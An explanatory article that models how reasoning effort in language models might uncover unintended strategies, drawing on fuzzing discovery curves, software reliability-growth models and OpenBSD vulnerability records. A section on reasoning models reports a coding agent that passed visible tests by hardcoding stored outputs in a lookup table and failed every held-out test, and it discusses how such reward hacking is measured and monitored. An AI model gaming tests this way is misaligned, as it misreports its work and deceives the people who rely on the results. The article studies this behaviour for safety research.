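# Vulnerability-discovery curves in fuzzing and penetration testing as a model of reasoning effort

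## Why compare a model's reasoning to a search for vulnerabilities?

A vulnerability-discovery curve plots the number of distinct security flaws found in a piece of software against the effort spent searching for them. Software testers have kept such records for decades. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also spend varying amounts of effort on a task. A model may write a few lines before it answers, or many thousands. More reasoning gives a model more chances to solve the problem, but it may also give it more chances to find a way of scoring well that the task's author did not want. Vulnerability-discovery curves might describe how the number of such finds grows with effort. This is only an analogy, because the curves were measured on software such as web browsers and file parsers, not on language models.

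### Searching software for flaws

*Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for software flaws, describes a vulnerability as an undesirable and "likely unintended feature" of software or hardware that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists.

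Fuzzing means feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces it to a stormy night in 1988, when noise on a telephone line garbled the commands one of the chapter's authors was typing and crashed the programs that read them. Students in his course then crashed between 25% and 33% of the Unix utilities they tried. Testers call a way to detect wrong output an oracle, and fuzzing's oracle is very crude. In the chapter's example, a compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass because it did not crash.

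A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without learning from earlier ones. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached new code, and makes small random changes to them. Böhme (2023) shows the difference with a program that crashes only on the four characters "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so a blackbox fuzzer needs about 256⁴, or four billion, inputs on average. A greybox fuzzer that changes one character at a time has a one-in-four chance of picking the right position and a one-in-256 chance of picking the right value, so the first correct character takes about 1,024 inputs. The fuzzer then has two saved inputs to choose between, which doubles the expected number of inputs for the next character. With three saved inputs the number triples, and with four it quadruples, for a total of roughly 10,000 inputs.

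People also search for flaws. In a penetration test, evaluators imitate real attacks on a system, and in most tests they look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one, according to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. A bug bounty offers outside researchers money to find and report vulnerabilities in specific systems, according to CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency.

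### The discovery curve

A card collector faces the same problem. Suppose an album has 100 equally common cards and each packet holds one. The first packet always brings a new card. Once the album is half full, each packet has a 50% chance of bringing a new one, and the last missing card takes another 100 packets on average. The first 50 cards take about 69 packets on average, and the other 50 take about 450. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, compare the search for bugs to collecting baseball cards. Reid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, quotes the line in reading notes on their paper.

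Unlike the cards in this album, the bugs in a program are not equally common. One may turn up in every thousandth input and another in every billionth. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest, catching the abundant species many times and missing many of the rare ones. "Species" now refers to any distinct thing a search can find, whether a bug, a branch of a program or a strategy. The discovery probability is the chance that the next trial finds a new species. For the card collector, it starts at one and falls to one in a hundred when only the last card is missing. If a search for flaws has found none, the chance that the next trial reveals one is called the residual risk.

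Four shapes of curve matter here. A steady curve adds the same number of finds every hour. On a power-law curve, finds rise as effort raised to a fixed exponent, usually below one, so each doubling of effort multiplies the total by the same factor. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds about the same number of finds. A saturating curve levels off because the search has found almost everything it can reach. The shape depends on how common the different species are. In the invented numbers below, all four curves have ten finds after the first unit of effort.

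| Units of effort | Steady | Power-law (exponent ½) | Logarithmic | Saturating (20 species in all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 320 | 60 | 20 |

The three bending curves stay within one find of each other up to four units of effort, but at a thousand units they imply very different things about what is left to discover. A short record of a search can therefore show that finds are slowing down, but not whether they will stop.

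### Reasoning models and unintended strategies

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text a language model writes while working toward an answer. The model can try an approach in this text, detect that it fails, and switch to another. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The same number of tokens can be used for one long attempt that builds on itself (a serial search) or divided among many separate attempts (a parallel search).

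An unintended strategy is a way to score well on a task that the task's author did not want. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers had coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs, build thirty systems from scratch, including a C compiler. The agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. The researchers held back further tests that combined features the specification already required, so an implementation that followed the specification should pass both sets.

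In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

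Few cases are so clear-cut. Zhao and colleagues' agents also built a database that handled each type of query correctly on its own but failed when a query combined them. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and the researchers do not regard this as deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on tests, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because the code may simply be bad. For ordinary programming problems, its monitor instead checks for values copied from the visible tests or answers written directly into the program.

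### The proposed correspondence

A vulnerability and an unintended strategy are both gaps between what an author wrote and what the author meant. The program accepts an input that its programmer never considered, and the test suite accepts a lookup table that its writer would have rejected on sight. The proposed comparison matches each part of the search for vulnerabilities to a part of the model's search for strategies.

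| Search for flaws in software | Reasoning by a language model |
|---|---|
| Test input | Candidate idea: one approach that the model considers or tries |
| Bug | Unintended strategy |
| Machine time | Tokens |
| Crash | High score |

The comparison can also extend to how a search builds on itself. A model in a long chain of thought works from what it has already written, as a greybox fuzzer works from saved inputs. Separate attempts at a task look more like independent fuzzing runs. All of this is a hypothesis, and the measurements on AI agents below test it.

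Some rows match more closely than others. Machine time and tokens are easy to count. Ideas are harder to count because nothing marks where one ends and the next begins, and a thousand tokens may contain ten ideas or a single one worked out at length. The match between a crash and a high score is the loosest, because a crash is always a failure of the program, whereas an honest solution can also get a high score. A fuzzer can therefore count crashes unattended, but detecting unintended strategies requires a further check, such as held-out tests or a judge who reads the code.

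Bugs and strategies both need sorting before anyone can count them as species. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016) reports 60,000 fuzzing runs that produced 4,000 crashes but only 363 unique bugs. Sorting crashes has a fairly firm basis, because a programmer can trace a crash to the faulty code behind it, as the students at Wisconsin did. Strategies have no agreed unit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, lists "visible-test overfitting" (code shaped to the tests on view) separately from tampering with the tests and from patches written with the grading system in mind. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models after training that rewarded misbehaviour, counts hardcoding the tests, or passing them in any other way without solving the task, as a hack in its coding tasks. The same transcripts could yield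 three species under the first scheme and one under the second, so a discovery curve for strategies depends on the scheme in a way that a curve for bugs mostly does not.

### Three questions that are easily confused

"Does longer reasoning find more unintended strategies?" can mean at least three things: how many distinct strategies a search finds, how likely one run is to find at least one, or whether the model uses what it finds. A discovery curve measures only the number of distinct strategies.

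That number can be high when a single run's chance of finding any at all is low, and vice versa. If a coding task has exactly one shortcut, and it is obvious, nearly every run finds it, but the count of distinct strategies stays at one however long the search goes on. If a task instead has fifty obscure shortcuts, and each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each of them, only about 5% of runs find anything, but 5,000 runs together will find nearly all fifty. A safety team concerned with a single deployed model answering a single request needs the chance per run, while a team trying to close every loophole before training starts needs the number of distinct shortcuts.

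In fuzzing, too, more effort can make finding a particular bug almost certain well before it adds many bugs to the total. Böhme and Falk report that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the known bugs in half the time, but each additional unknown bug may require another doubling.

The chance of a hack per run also depends on which runs are counted. *Countdown-Code* computes its hacking rate only over solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails all of them would otherwise appear perfectly honest. This is a sensible way to measure a model's propensity to cheat, but to get the chance that an arbitrary run ends in a hack, you would have to include the failed runs too.

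Finding a strategy and using it are separate steps. In the compiler run, a search procedure called AIDE had both programs as candidates and picked the lookup table because it ranked them by visible score. If it had ranked them by held-out score, it would have picked the genuine compiler, but the number of strategies found would have been the same. Instructions can also affect whether a model uses a strategy it has found. *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes a prompt that tells the model to stop if it finds a faulty test and not to bend the code to pass it. A model that finds such a test and obeys has discovered a way to cheat without using it. Most measurements record what a model submitted, so they can miss strategies it found but did not use.

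## What decides whether finds keep coming or level off?

The shape of a discovery curve depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty. If all the flaws are about equally hard to hit, the search finds most of them in one stretch and then almost nothing. If some are millions of times harder to hit than others, new finds can keep arriving long after the easy ones have gone. The basic calculation assumes that trials are independent and that each flaw's chance of turning up stays the same. These assumptions fit a blackbox fuzzer fairly well, but they fit a greybox fuzzer less well because the inputs it saves change what it is likely to hit next.

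### The chance of finding one flaw

Suppose each trial has a chance p of hitting a particular flaw. One trial misses it with chance 1 − p, and n trials in a row all miss it with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

Q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has a chance p = 0.001 of hitting a particular flaw, ten trials have a 1.0% chance of finding it and a hundred have a 9.5% chance, so at first the chance grows almost in proportion to effort. A thousand trials have a 63% chance, rather than the 100% that strict proportion would give, because some trials hit the flaw after it has already been found. Four thousand trials raise the chance to 98%.

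The 63% is 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and any rare flaw reaches it after about 1/p trials. Böhme and Falk show that on a chart where each step to the right doubles the effort, the curve for a single flaw gets steeper until it reaches 63% and then flattens towards 100%. They compare the early stretch to buying lottery tickets, where two tickets give twice the chance of one. Someone who wants one particular rare flaw therefore gets nearly full value from extra machines until the odds of success are better than even.

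### From one flaw to many

The expected number of flaws found after n trials is the sum of these chances over all the flaws in the program:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that one trial hits flaw i. The sum is correct even when one input triggers several flaws, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

After n trials, the next one should add Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ new flaws on average. Every term shrinks as n grows, so the expected curve can't bend upwards if the chances pᵢ stay fixed. If a real record bends upwards for long, something has made the remaining flaws easier to hit, as the saved inputs did in the "bad!" example.

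As a rough rule, S(n) is close to the number of flaws whose chance of being found in one trial is above 1/n. After n trials, the search has almost certainly found a flaw whose chance is well above 1/n and missed one whose chance is well below it. Each doubling of effort halves this threshold, so the shape of the curve depends on how many flaws have chances between the old threshold and the new one.

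### How the spread of chances sets the shape

Three hypothetical programs differ in how likely their flaws are to be found. The first has 320 flaws, each with a 0.001 chance of being found per trial. The second also has 320 flaws, but their chances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. Ten flaws have chances between 1 and ½, ten between ½ and ¼, and so on. The third has an endless list of flaws, and the chance of finding each is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank. The second most likely flaw is a quarter as likely to be found as the first, the third is a ninth as likely, and the chances add up to one.

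| Trials | 320 flaws, equal chances | 320 flaws, log-even chances | Endless list, chances falling as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 202 | 108 | 43 |
| 2,000 | 277 | 118 | 61 |
| 4,000 | 314 | 128 | 87 |
| 8,000 | 320 | 138 | 123 |
| 1,000,000 | 320 | 208 | 1,381 |

If all 320 flaws are equally likely to be found in any one trial, each becomes likely to turn up after about the same number of trials, and the curve then levels off. Doubling the trials from 1,000 to 2,000 finds 74 more flaws, the next doubling finds 37, and the one after that finds fewer than six.

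When the flaws' chances of being found are spread evenly on a log scale, each doubling of n adds another ten flaws, so the total grows logarithmically. This continues until n gets close to 2³². The doublings around that point add about seven, then five, then two or three, after which there are no more to find. Böhme and Falk use the same distribution in their simulation but call it a power law, which is confusing because the curve it produces is logarithmic.

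The third program gives power-law growth. If the flaw of rank j has chance c/j², its chance exceeds the threshold 1/n when j is less than √(cn), so the number of flaws within reach grows as the square root of effort. More generally, if the chance falls as c·j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, about (cn)^α flaws are within reach. Doubling the effort then multiplies that number by 2^α, or about 1.41 when α is ½.

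Samuel Karlin proved the exact version in 1967. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) restate it in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* for balls thrown into an endless row of boxes, each standing for a species. For chances of exactly this form, the number of occupied boxes approaches Γ(1 − α)·(cn)^α, where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous extension of the factorial. The threshold rule therefore gives the right exponent but too low a total, by a factor of about 1.8 when α is ½. Conversely, if finds grow as n^α forever, the chances must fall as rank to the power −1/α, apart from a factor that changes very slowly.

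The program with the fewest finds after a thousand trials has by far the most after a million. Early finds mostly reflect how many easy flaws there are, and later growth depends on the rare ones.

A logarithmic curve can also come from an endless list of flaws. If each flaw is half as likely to be found as the one before it, every doubling of effort adds about one more find. According to Gnedin and colleagues, finds from an endless list must grow without bound and more slowly than in proportion to effort, but the shape of the curve can otherwise be fairly arbitrary.

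It is less clear which spread of failure rates real software has. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, cites two patterns from earlier work. In repeated debugging experiments, Nagel estimated failure rates that fell by a roughly constant factor from one flaw to the next, which would mean logarithmic growth in finds. A record from IBM fitted a power of the rate instead. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, start from a third pattern suggested by prior research, in which the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. The finds per doubling should then rise, peak and fall. If the bell curve is wide, growth would look logarithmic for a long stretch in the middle of the search.

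### How much failure can remain

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how often a program can still fail after a period of use. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* assumes that engineers fix each flaw as soon as it causes a failure, that fixes don't change the other flaws' failure rates, and that people keep using the program in the same way.

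A flaw that causes λ failures per hour on average survives t hours of use with chance e^(−λt). If it survives, it goes on causing λ failures per hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore

λ · e^(−λt)

This is small for a very active flaw, which engineers have almost certainly corrected by then. It is also small for a very rare flaw, which hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, take the derivative with respect to λ, which is (1 − λt)·e^(−λt). It equals zero when λ = 1/t, and at that point the contribution is 1/(e·t). No flaw can contribute more than this, whatever its failure rate, so N flaws together contribute at most

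N / (e·t)

The worst flaw is one that the search had a 63% chance of finding already, the same turning point as in Q(n).

For a program that starts with 320 flaws, the bound after 1,000 hours is 0.118 failures per hour, or one failure every 8.5 hours. After 10,000 hours, it is one every 85 hours. The worst case is when every flaw causes failures at the same rate, because all the flaws then reach their maximum contribution at the same time. If each of the 320 flaws causes 0.001 failures per hour, the program's failure rate equals the bound at 1,000 hours.

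When flaws' rates are spread evenly on a log scale, only a few flaws are near their maximum contribution to the expected failure rate at any one time. If the 320 flaws have rates from 1 per hour down to 2⁻³² per hour, the expected failure rate after 1,000 hours is about 0.014 per hour, an eighth of the bound. For rates that span five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about four times too pessimistic.

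A low failure rate is weak evidence of how many flaws are left. After 1,000 hours, the log-even program has about 212 flaws left and the program with equal flaws has about 118, yet the log-even program fails only an eighth as often. That is good for ordinary users, who run into flaws at these rates, but less reassuring if an attacker looks for the rare ones by another method.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several records of real failures. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because an earlier correction had introduced a fault. A telephone switch sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the predicted minimum. In two older data sets, the software sometimes failed more often than the bound allowed. Bishop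 and Bloomfield attributed this to changes in how people used the software, since a new kind of use exposes flaws that earlier use didn't reach.

The assumptions matter less over long periods. If a correction introduces a new flaw, time is counted from zero for that flaw alone, and after enough further use its maximum contribution is about the same as the replaced flaw's. If engineers need to see d failures before they can locate a flaw, the bound becomes d times larger.

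The bound always falls as t grows, but only because N is finite. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider a program with infinitely many infinitely small flaws. Correcting one makes no measurable difference, so the failure rate never improves and the number of finds grows steadily with time. An engineer therefore needs a separate estimate of N to use the bound, such as one based on the program's length. In the comparisons with the telephone switch and the two older data sets, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed about 50% more faults than anyone had found.

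### Why a short record cannot reveal a ceiling

In principle, N can be read off the discovery curve. Miller shows that the complete expected curve determines the failure rate of every flaw, so two different sets of flaws can never produce the same expected curve for all time. However, a real record covers only a limited period and contains one search's actual finds, which scatter around the expected number.

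A limited stretch of testing can reveal little about whether finds will keep coming. The log-even program has 320 flaws. A second program could have those same flaws plus infinitely many more, ten for each further halving below 2⁻³². After a million trials, the expected number of finds is 208 for both programs, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a flaw.

Chance variation is far larger than that. Gnedin and colleagues show that, in a version of the model where hits on different species are independent, the variance of the number found equals the expected number of new finds from doubling the effort. For the log-even program, this variance is ten, so the count typically varies by about three between searches. No analysis of the first million trials could reliably distinguish the two programs. The same is true of the three bending curves in the first section, where chance alone would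 shift the early counts by one to three finds.

A flat curve can also mislead, because many hard-to-find flaws may remain. The second part of Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* considers a program with two similarly sized groups of flaws, one much harder to find than the other. For example, suppose the program with 320 equal flaws has another 320, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of being found per trial. After 8,000 trials, the search has found practically all of the first group and most likely none of the second. The curve appears to have leveled off at 320, although half the flaws remain. The first flaw from the second group should turn up after about 31,000 trials, and finding about 200 of them takes ten million trials.

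A formula can fit the existing record well without showing whether finds will keep coming or level off. The first part of Microsoft Research's 2014 post shows that if each flaw has a fixed chance of being found, every fuzzing curve is a mixture of saturating curves, one for each level of difficulty. In the post, a single level fitted real fuzzing data reasonably well, and three levels gave a virtually perfect fit. But a formula with one or three levels always has a ceiling, because fitting it means assuming a finite number of flaws. A logarithm or a power law fitted to the same points would have no ceiling. Over the measured range the formulas may differ by less than the noise, so the forecast largely depends on which one is chosen.

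Short-range forecasts are safer, because a hidden group of flaws can disturb a forecast only if the trials it covers have a fair chance of hitting the group. If the group's combined chance per trial is well below 1/n, the first n trials will probably miss it, however many flaws it has. Doubling the number of trials will probably not reveal it either, but running a thousand times as many might. Microsoft Research likewise concludes that only short-term or medium-term extrapolation is possible.

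Even a real ceiling on finds may be due to the search method. The chances pᵢ depend on the fuzzer as well as the program, and a flaw that one fuzzer almost never hits may be easy for another. The Microsoft post points out that after a sophisticated fuzzer has run millions of trials, a new one written in five lines of Python can still find many more bugs. Its author infers from this that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year, but the post does not report a test of this.

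The post also describes an early attempt to decide when to stop fuzzing. In 2008, Jason Shirk, Lars Opstad and Dave Weinstein presented results from fuzzing more than 250 file parsers in Windows Vista. Most of the parsers that crashed did so within 500,000 trials. They then ran one of their fuzzers for 27 million trials, and its curve still had not flattened.

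## Do the flaws in real software run out?

The evidence so far does not show that the flaws in real software run out. Discoveries have slowed over the years in some programs, but the records rarely include how much searching was done, so the slowdown may reflect less searching. Engineers have fitted formulas to such records since the 1970s, partly to decide when a program is ready for release. Only some of these formulas put a limit on the total number of flaws that can be found.

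### Four models of reliability growth

Engineers call it reliability growth when a program fails less often as people correct its faults. In the simplest model, introduced by Jelinski and Moranda in 1972, a program starts with N faults that each cause failures at the same rate φ, and engineers correct each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. The program's failure rate is therefore φ times the number of faults left. With 320 faults that each cause 0.001 failures per hour, the rate is 0.32 failures per hour at the start and 0.16 after 160 corrections.

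The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 gives a curve of the same shape but treats the total number of faults as random. The curve's ceiling, a, is the average number of faults that testing would eventually find, and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault.

In the Musa-Okumoto model of 1984, each correction lowers the failure rate by the same percentage rather than the same amount, so early corrections help much more than late ones. The rate starts at λ₀, and θ sets how quickly it falls. If θ is 0.069, the rate halves with every ten flaws found and corrected, and in the long run each doubling of testing time uncovers about ten more.

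The power-law model goes back to James Duane, who noticed in 1964 that the cumulative failures of machinery under development followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. In his formula, α sets the scale and β is the exponent. If β is below one, the rate of discovery falls over time.

| Model | Expected finds by time t | Rate of new finds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | φ × faults left | N |
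| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | ab·e^(−bt) | a |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) | None |
| Duane | αt^β | αβt^(β−1) | None |

A program with a finite number of faults cannot follow either of the last two curves forever, but it can follow one for as long as anyone is likely to test it. Musa and Okumoto meant t to be execution time, the hours a program spends running, but most security records have only calendar dates.

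### Why long testing helps so slowly

If all faults were equally easy to hit, testing would soon make software very reliable. After 10,000 hours, the program with 320 equal faults would fail about once every eight years. Large systems improve far more slowly. The chance that the next test fails tends to fall only as k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as much testing. Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain this pattern in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*.

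Their argument begins with the bound that, after t tests, the chance of failure is at most N₀/t, where N₀ is the number of bugs the program had at the start. This is a looser version of the N/(e·t) bound from the previous section.

Brady and his co-authors then argue that a large system stays close to a k/t curve for most of its testing. This argument is weaker, because the program with equal faults also stays within the upper limit, but its failure rate soon drops far below any k/t curve. The k/t pattern requires faults with very different failure rates, and Brady's group infers that large systems have such faults from how hard these systems are to debug.

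If the failure rate falls as k/t, the number of faults with failure rates near ε must be roughly proportional to 1/ε. This is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, like that of the program in the previous section, where every halving of the rate brought another ten flaws. For that program k is about 14.4, which gives 0.014 failures per hour after 1,000 hours and matches the direct calculation. The number of bugs found grows as k log t, so in the long run the k/t pattern is the same as the Musa-Okumoto model, with k equal to 1/θ.

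The main evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of the fault histories of IBM's software. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single user would meet each one about once in 5,000 years of running the software. IBM knew about them because many customers ran the same code. Across 5,000 installations, a fault that rare causes about one failure a year. Adams concluded that installing fixes in advance was worthwhile mainly for a few troublesome faults, which tended to be found early. For most faults found later, a typical user did better to wait for a problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

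Brady and colleagues read Adams's data as following two patterns. The number of faults near a given failure rate ε is roughly proportional to ε^(−1.5) among the more troublesome faults and to 1/ε among the rarer ones. Finds would therefore grow as the square root of effort at first and logarithmically later. A tester who fitted a curve to the early finds would then predict too many later ones, even though the total was nowhere near a ceiling.

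All of this describes one way of using the program. If a team runs t tests on only a tenth of a uniform program, that tenth is as well tested as if the team had run 10t tests on the whole program, while the rest is no better than before. Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience as developers, a team soon finds fewer and fewer bugs, but another tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds several important ones quite quickly.

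### Do security flaws follow the same curves?

Ordinary faults can show themselves while people go about their work. A vulnerability usually stays hidden until somebody looks for it, and people look harder at popular products. The best-known model built for security flaws, by Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, therefore has an S shape. If Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far and B the eventual total, new ones arrive at the rate

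A · Ω · (B − Ω)

where A is a constant. The factor Ω stands for growing attention and experience, and B − Ω for the shrinking supply. Solving the equation gives

Ω(t) = B / (1 + BC·e^(−ABt))

where C depends on how many flaws people know about at the start. Finds are slow at first, speed up until half the flaws have been found, and then slow down again. With a fixed chance of finding each flaw, the expected curve cannot bend upwards, so the early acceleration has to come from more or better searching. The slowdown is harder to read. The formula puts it down to a shrinking supply, but Alhazmi and Malaiya also describe users moving to newer versions at that stage, which gives attackers and researchers less reason to look.

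The S-shaped model has a built-in ceiling, and its slowdown mirrors its speed-up, but neither feature follows from how people search for flaws. Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen tested most of the published models on vulnerability records for web browsers, and scored separately how well each model fitted past records and how well it predicted later ones. A straight line was the best choice for the first six to twelve months after a release, so a young product's record may contain no usable information about a ceiling. S-shaped models did better later.

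In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that searching was depleting the supply of flaws at all. He was concerned because publishing a flaw helps attackers break into unpatched machines. If the supply is so large that attackers would probably never have found that flaw themselves, publishing it does harm and prevents very little.

He used data from ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST, on four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a statistically significant decline in the discovery rate for any of them. For Windows NT, the discoveries were so irregular that the Goel-Okumoto fit failed. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear fall in the rate.

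Rescorla claims only that these results don't rule out a constant rate, not that they show one. The samples were small. For FreeBSD, the average was around three finds per quarter, and the fitted line fell by about 0.3 each quarter. That would be a steep decline if it were real, but with 39 flaws it could easily be chance.

He also fitted a Goel-Okumoto curve to the whole data set, although he warned that this would exaggerate any decline. Many of the programs were only a few years old, so the data could not yet include flaws in them that take longer to find. The fit implied that people find half of all flaws within about 34 months and that the eventual total would be 1,521. His data already contained 1,391, which would leave only about 130 to find.

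### OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tried to answer Rescorla with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority and whose complete history of code changes was public. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every vulnerability reported until November 2005, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. For each flaw, they searched the old source code by hand to find when it first appeared.

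This let them separate old flaws from new ones. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in version 2.3, and Ozment and Schechter call these foundational. Later changes can't add to them, so a search that depletes the supply should find fewer of them as time goes on.

Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one short of the 87 counted elsewhere in the paper.) The 95% confidence intervals for the two halves, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A standard test for trends also found a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Even so, finding half of the foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years, and longer if many remain undiscovered.

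The shape of the decline is much less certain. When Ozment and Schechter divided the study into eight periods instead of two, the counts were so noisy that an exponential, an S-shaped curve or a straight line could have fitted them. They also tried seven reliability-growth models on the times between reports. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data acceptably and predicted the next report well enough. In that model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports per day to 0.024, or from about one every three weeks to one every six.

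From the same model, they estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws by the end of the study. This percentage is hard to interpret because the model's logarithmic curve has no ceiling. It predicts that people will keep finding flaws indefinitely, so there is no final total of which 67.6% could be a share. Their best evidence that the supply was shrinking comes from this same model.

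A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the formula. The three curves in the table use only the two counts, 58 and 28, and pass exactly through both. They are illustrations, not Ozment and Schechter's own fits.

| Years after May 1998 | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 7.5 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 15 | 106 | 119 | 128 |
| 37.5 | 112 | 166 | 215 |

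The Goel-Okumoto curve leaves only 26 flaws to be found after the end of the study, while the logarithmic curve and the power law set no limit. Over another seven and a half years, the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts about 20 more finds, the logarithmic curve about 33, and the power law about 42. Chance alone could shift any of these counts by five or six, so reports from those years would probably separate the Goel-Okumoto curve from the power law.

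In a later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They conclude that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

### Fewer flaws or less searching?

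The main weakness of nearly all these records is that they count finds per month or year, not per hour of searching. A fall in finds can mean that fewer flaws are left within reach, or that fewer people are looking. If people spent half as much time searching OpenBSD in the second half of the study, and the flaws were no harder to find, the expected number of foundational finds would have dropped from 58 to 29, almost exactly what happened. If people instead spent twice as much time, each hour of searching yielded only about a quarter as many finds as before.

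Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not correct for this, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Rescorla had the same problem and fewer ways to address it, because his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also the quantity he was trying to explain. Reporting across his whole database looked fairly steady from 1999 to 2003, but this is little evidence of how much attention any one ageing program received.

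Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a version of their model that replaces calendar time with the number of machines running the software. This is an improvement if attackers and researchers pay more attention to widely used software, but it is still a guess about effort, because more installations don't necessarily lead to more auditing.

Another substitute is the number of people working on repairs. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a server for Java programs. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. On this measure, a year with fewer fixes meant that fewer people were at work rather than that each person fixed less. But the causation could run either way, because a project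 with more vulnerabilities to fix will put more people on them. The people who repair flaws are also not always the ones who find them.

New code can have the opposite effect and hide a real decline. In OpenBSD's first seven release periods of about six months each, developers dealt with 55 foundational flaws. In the last seven they dealt with 29, a fall of 47%. If flaws in newer code are included, the totals are 73 and 60, a fall of 18%. Someone who looked only at these totals might have concluded, as Rescorla did about other systems, that searching had little effect.

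Some of the new code also appeared to be worse than the old. By the end of the study, people had reported 33 vulnerabilities per million lines added or changed in version 2.4, compared with 8.6 per million lines in the foundation. Ozment and Schechter suggest that the security software introduced in that version may have attracted extra attention, so the difference may partly reflect where people looked.

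The way flaws are counted also affects the results. OpenBSD includes software maintained by outside groups, which sometimes release one patch for several undisclosed flaws. Ozment and Schechter had to count each such patch as a single vulnerability, and they warn that this may make the supply of flaws seem to run out faster than it did.

### AI finds in old code

As the previous section explained, the search method may limit how many flaws are found, so a new kind of tool is a useful check. If it finds many flaws in code that people have examined for years, the flaws had not run out.

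In 2026, AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reported flaws in two pieces of software that testers have fuzzed for years. On 5 August it announced 21 issues in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video and audio. Later that month it announced six high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in the same library, including one that it says had survived for 19 years. In September it reported 16 catalogued vulnerabilities in Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. These are AISLE's own claims, listed alongside Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, an AISLE article that argues for the value of such tools.

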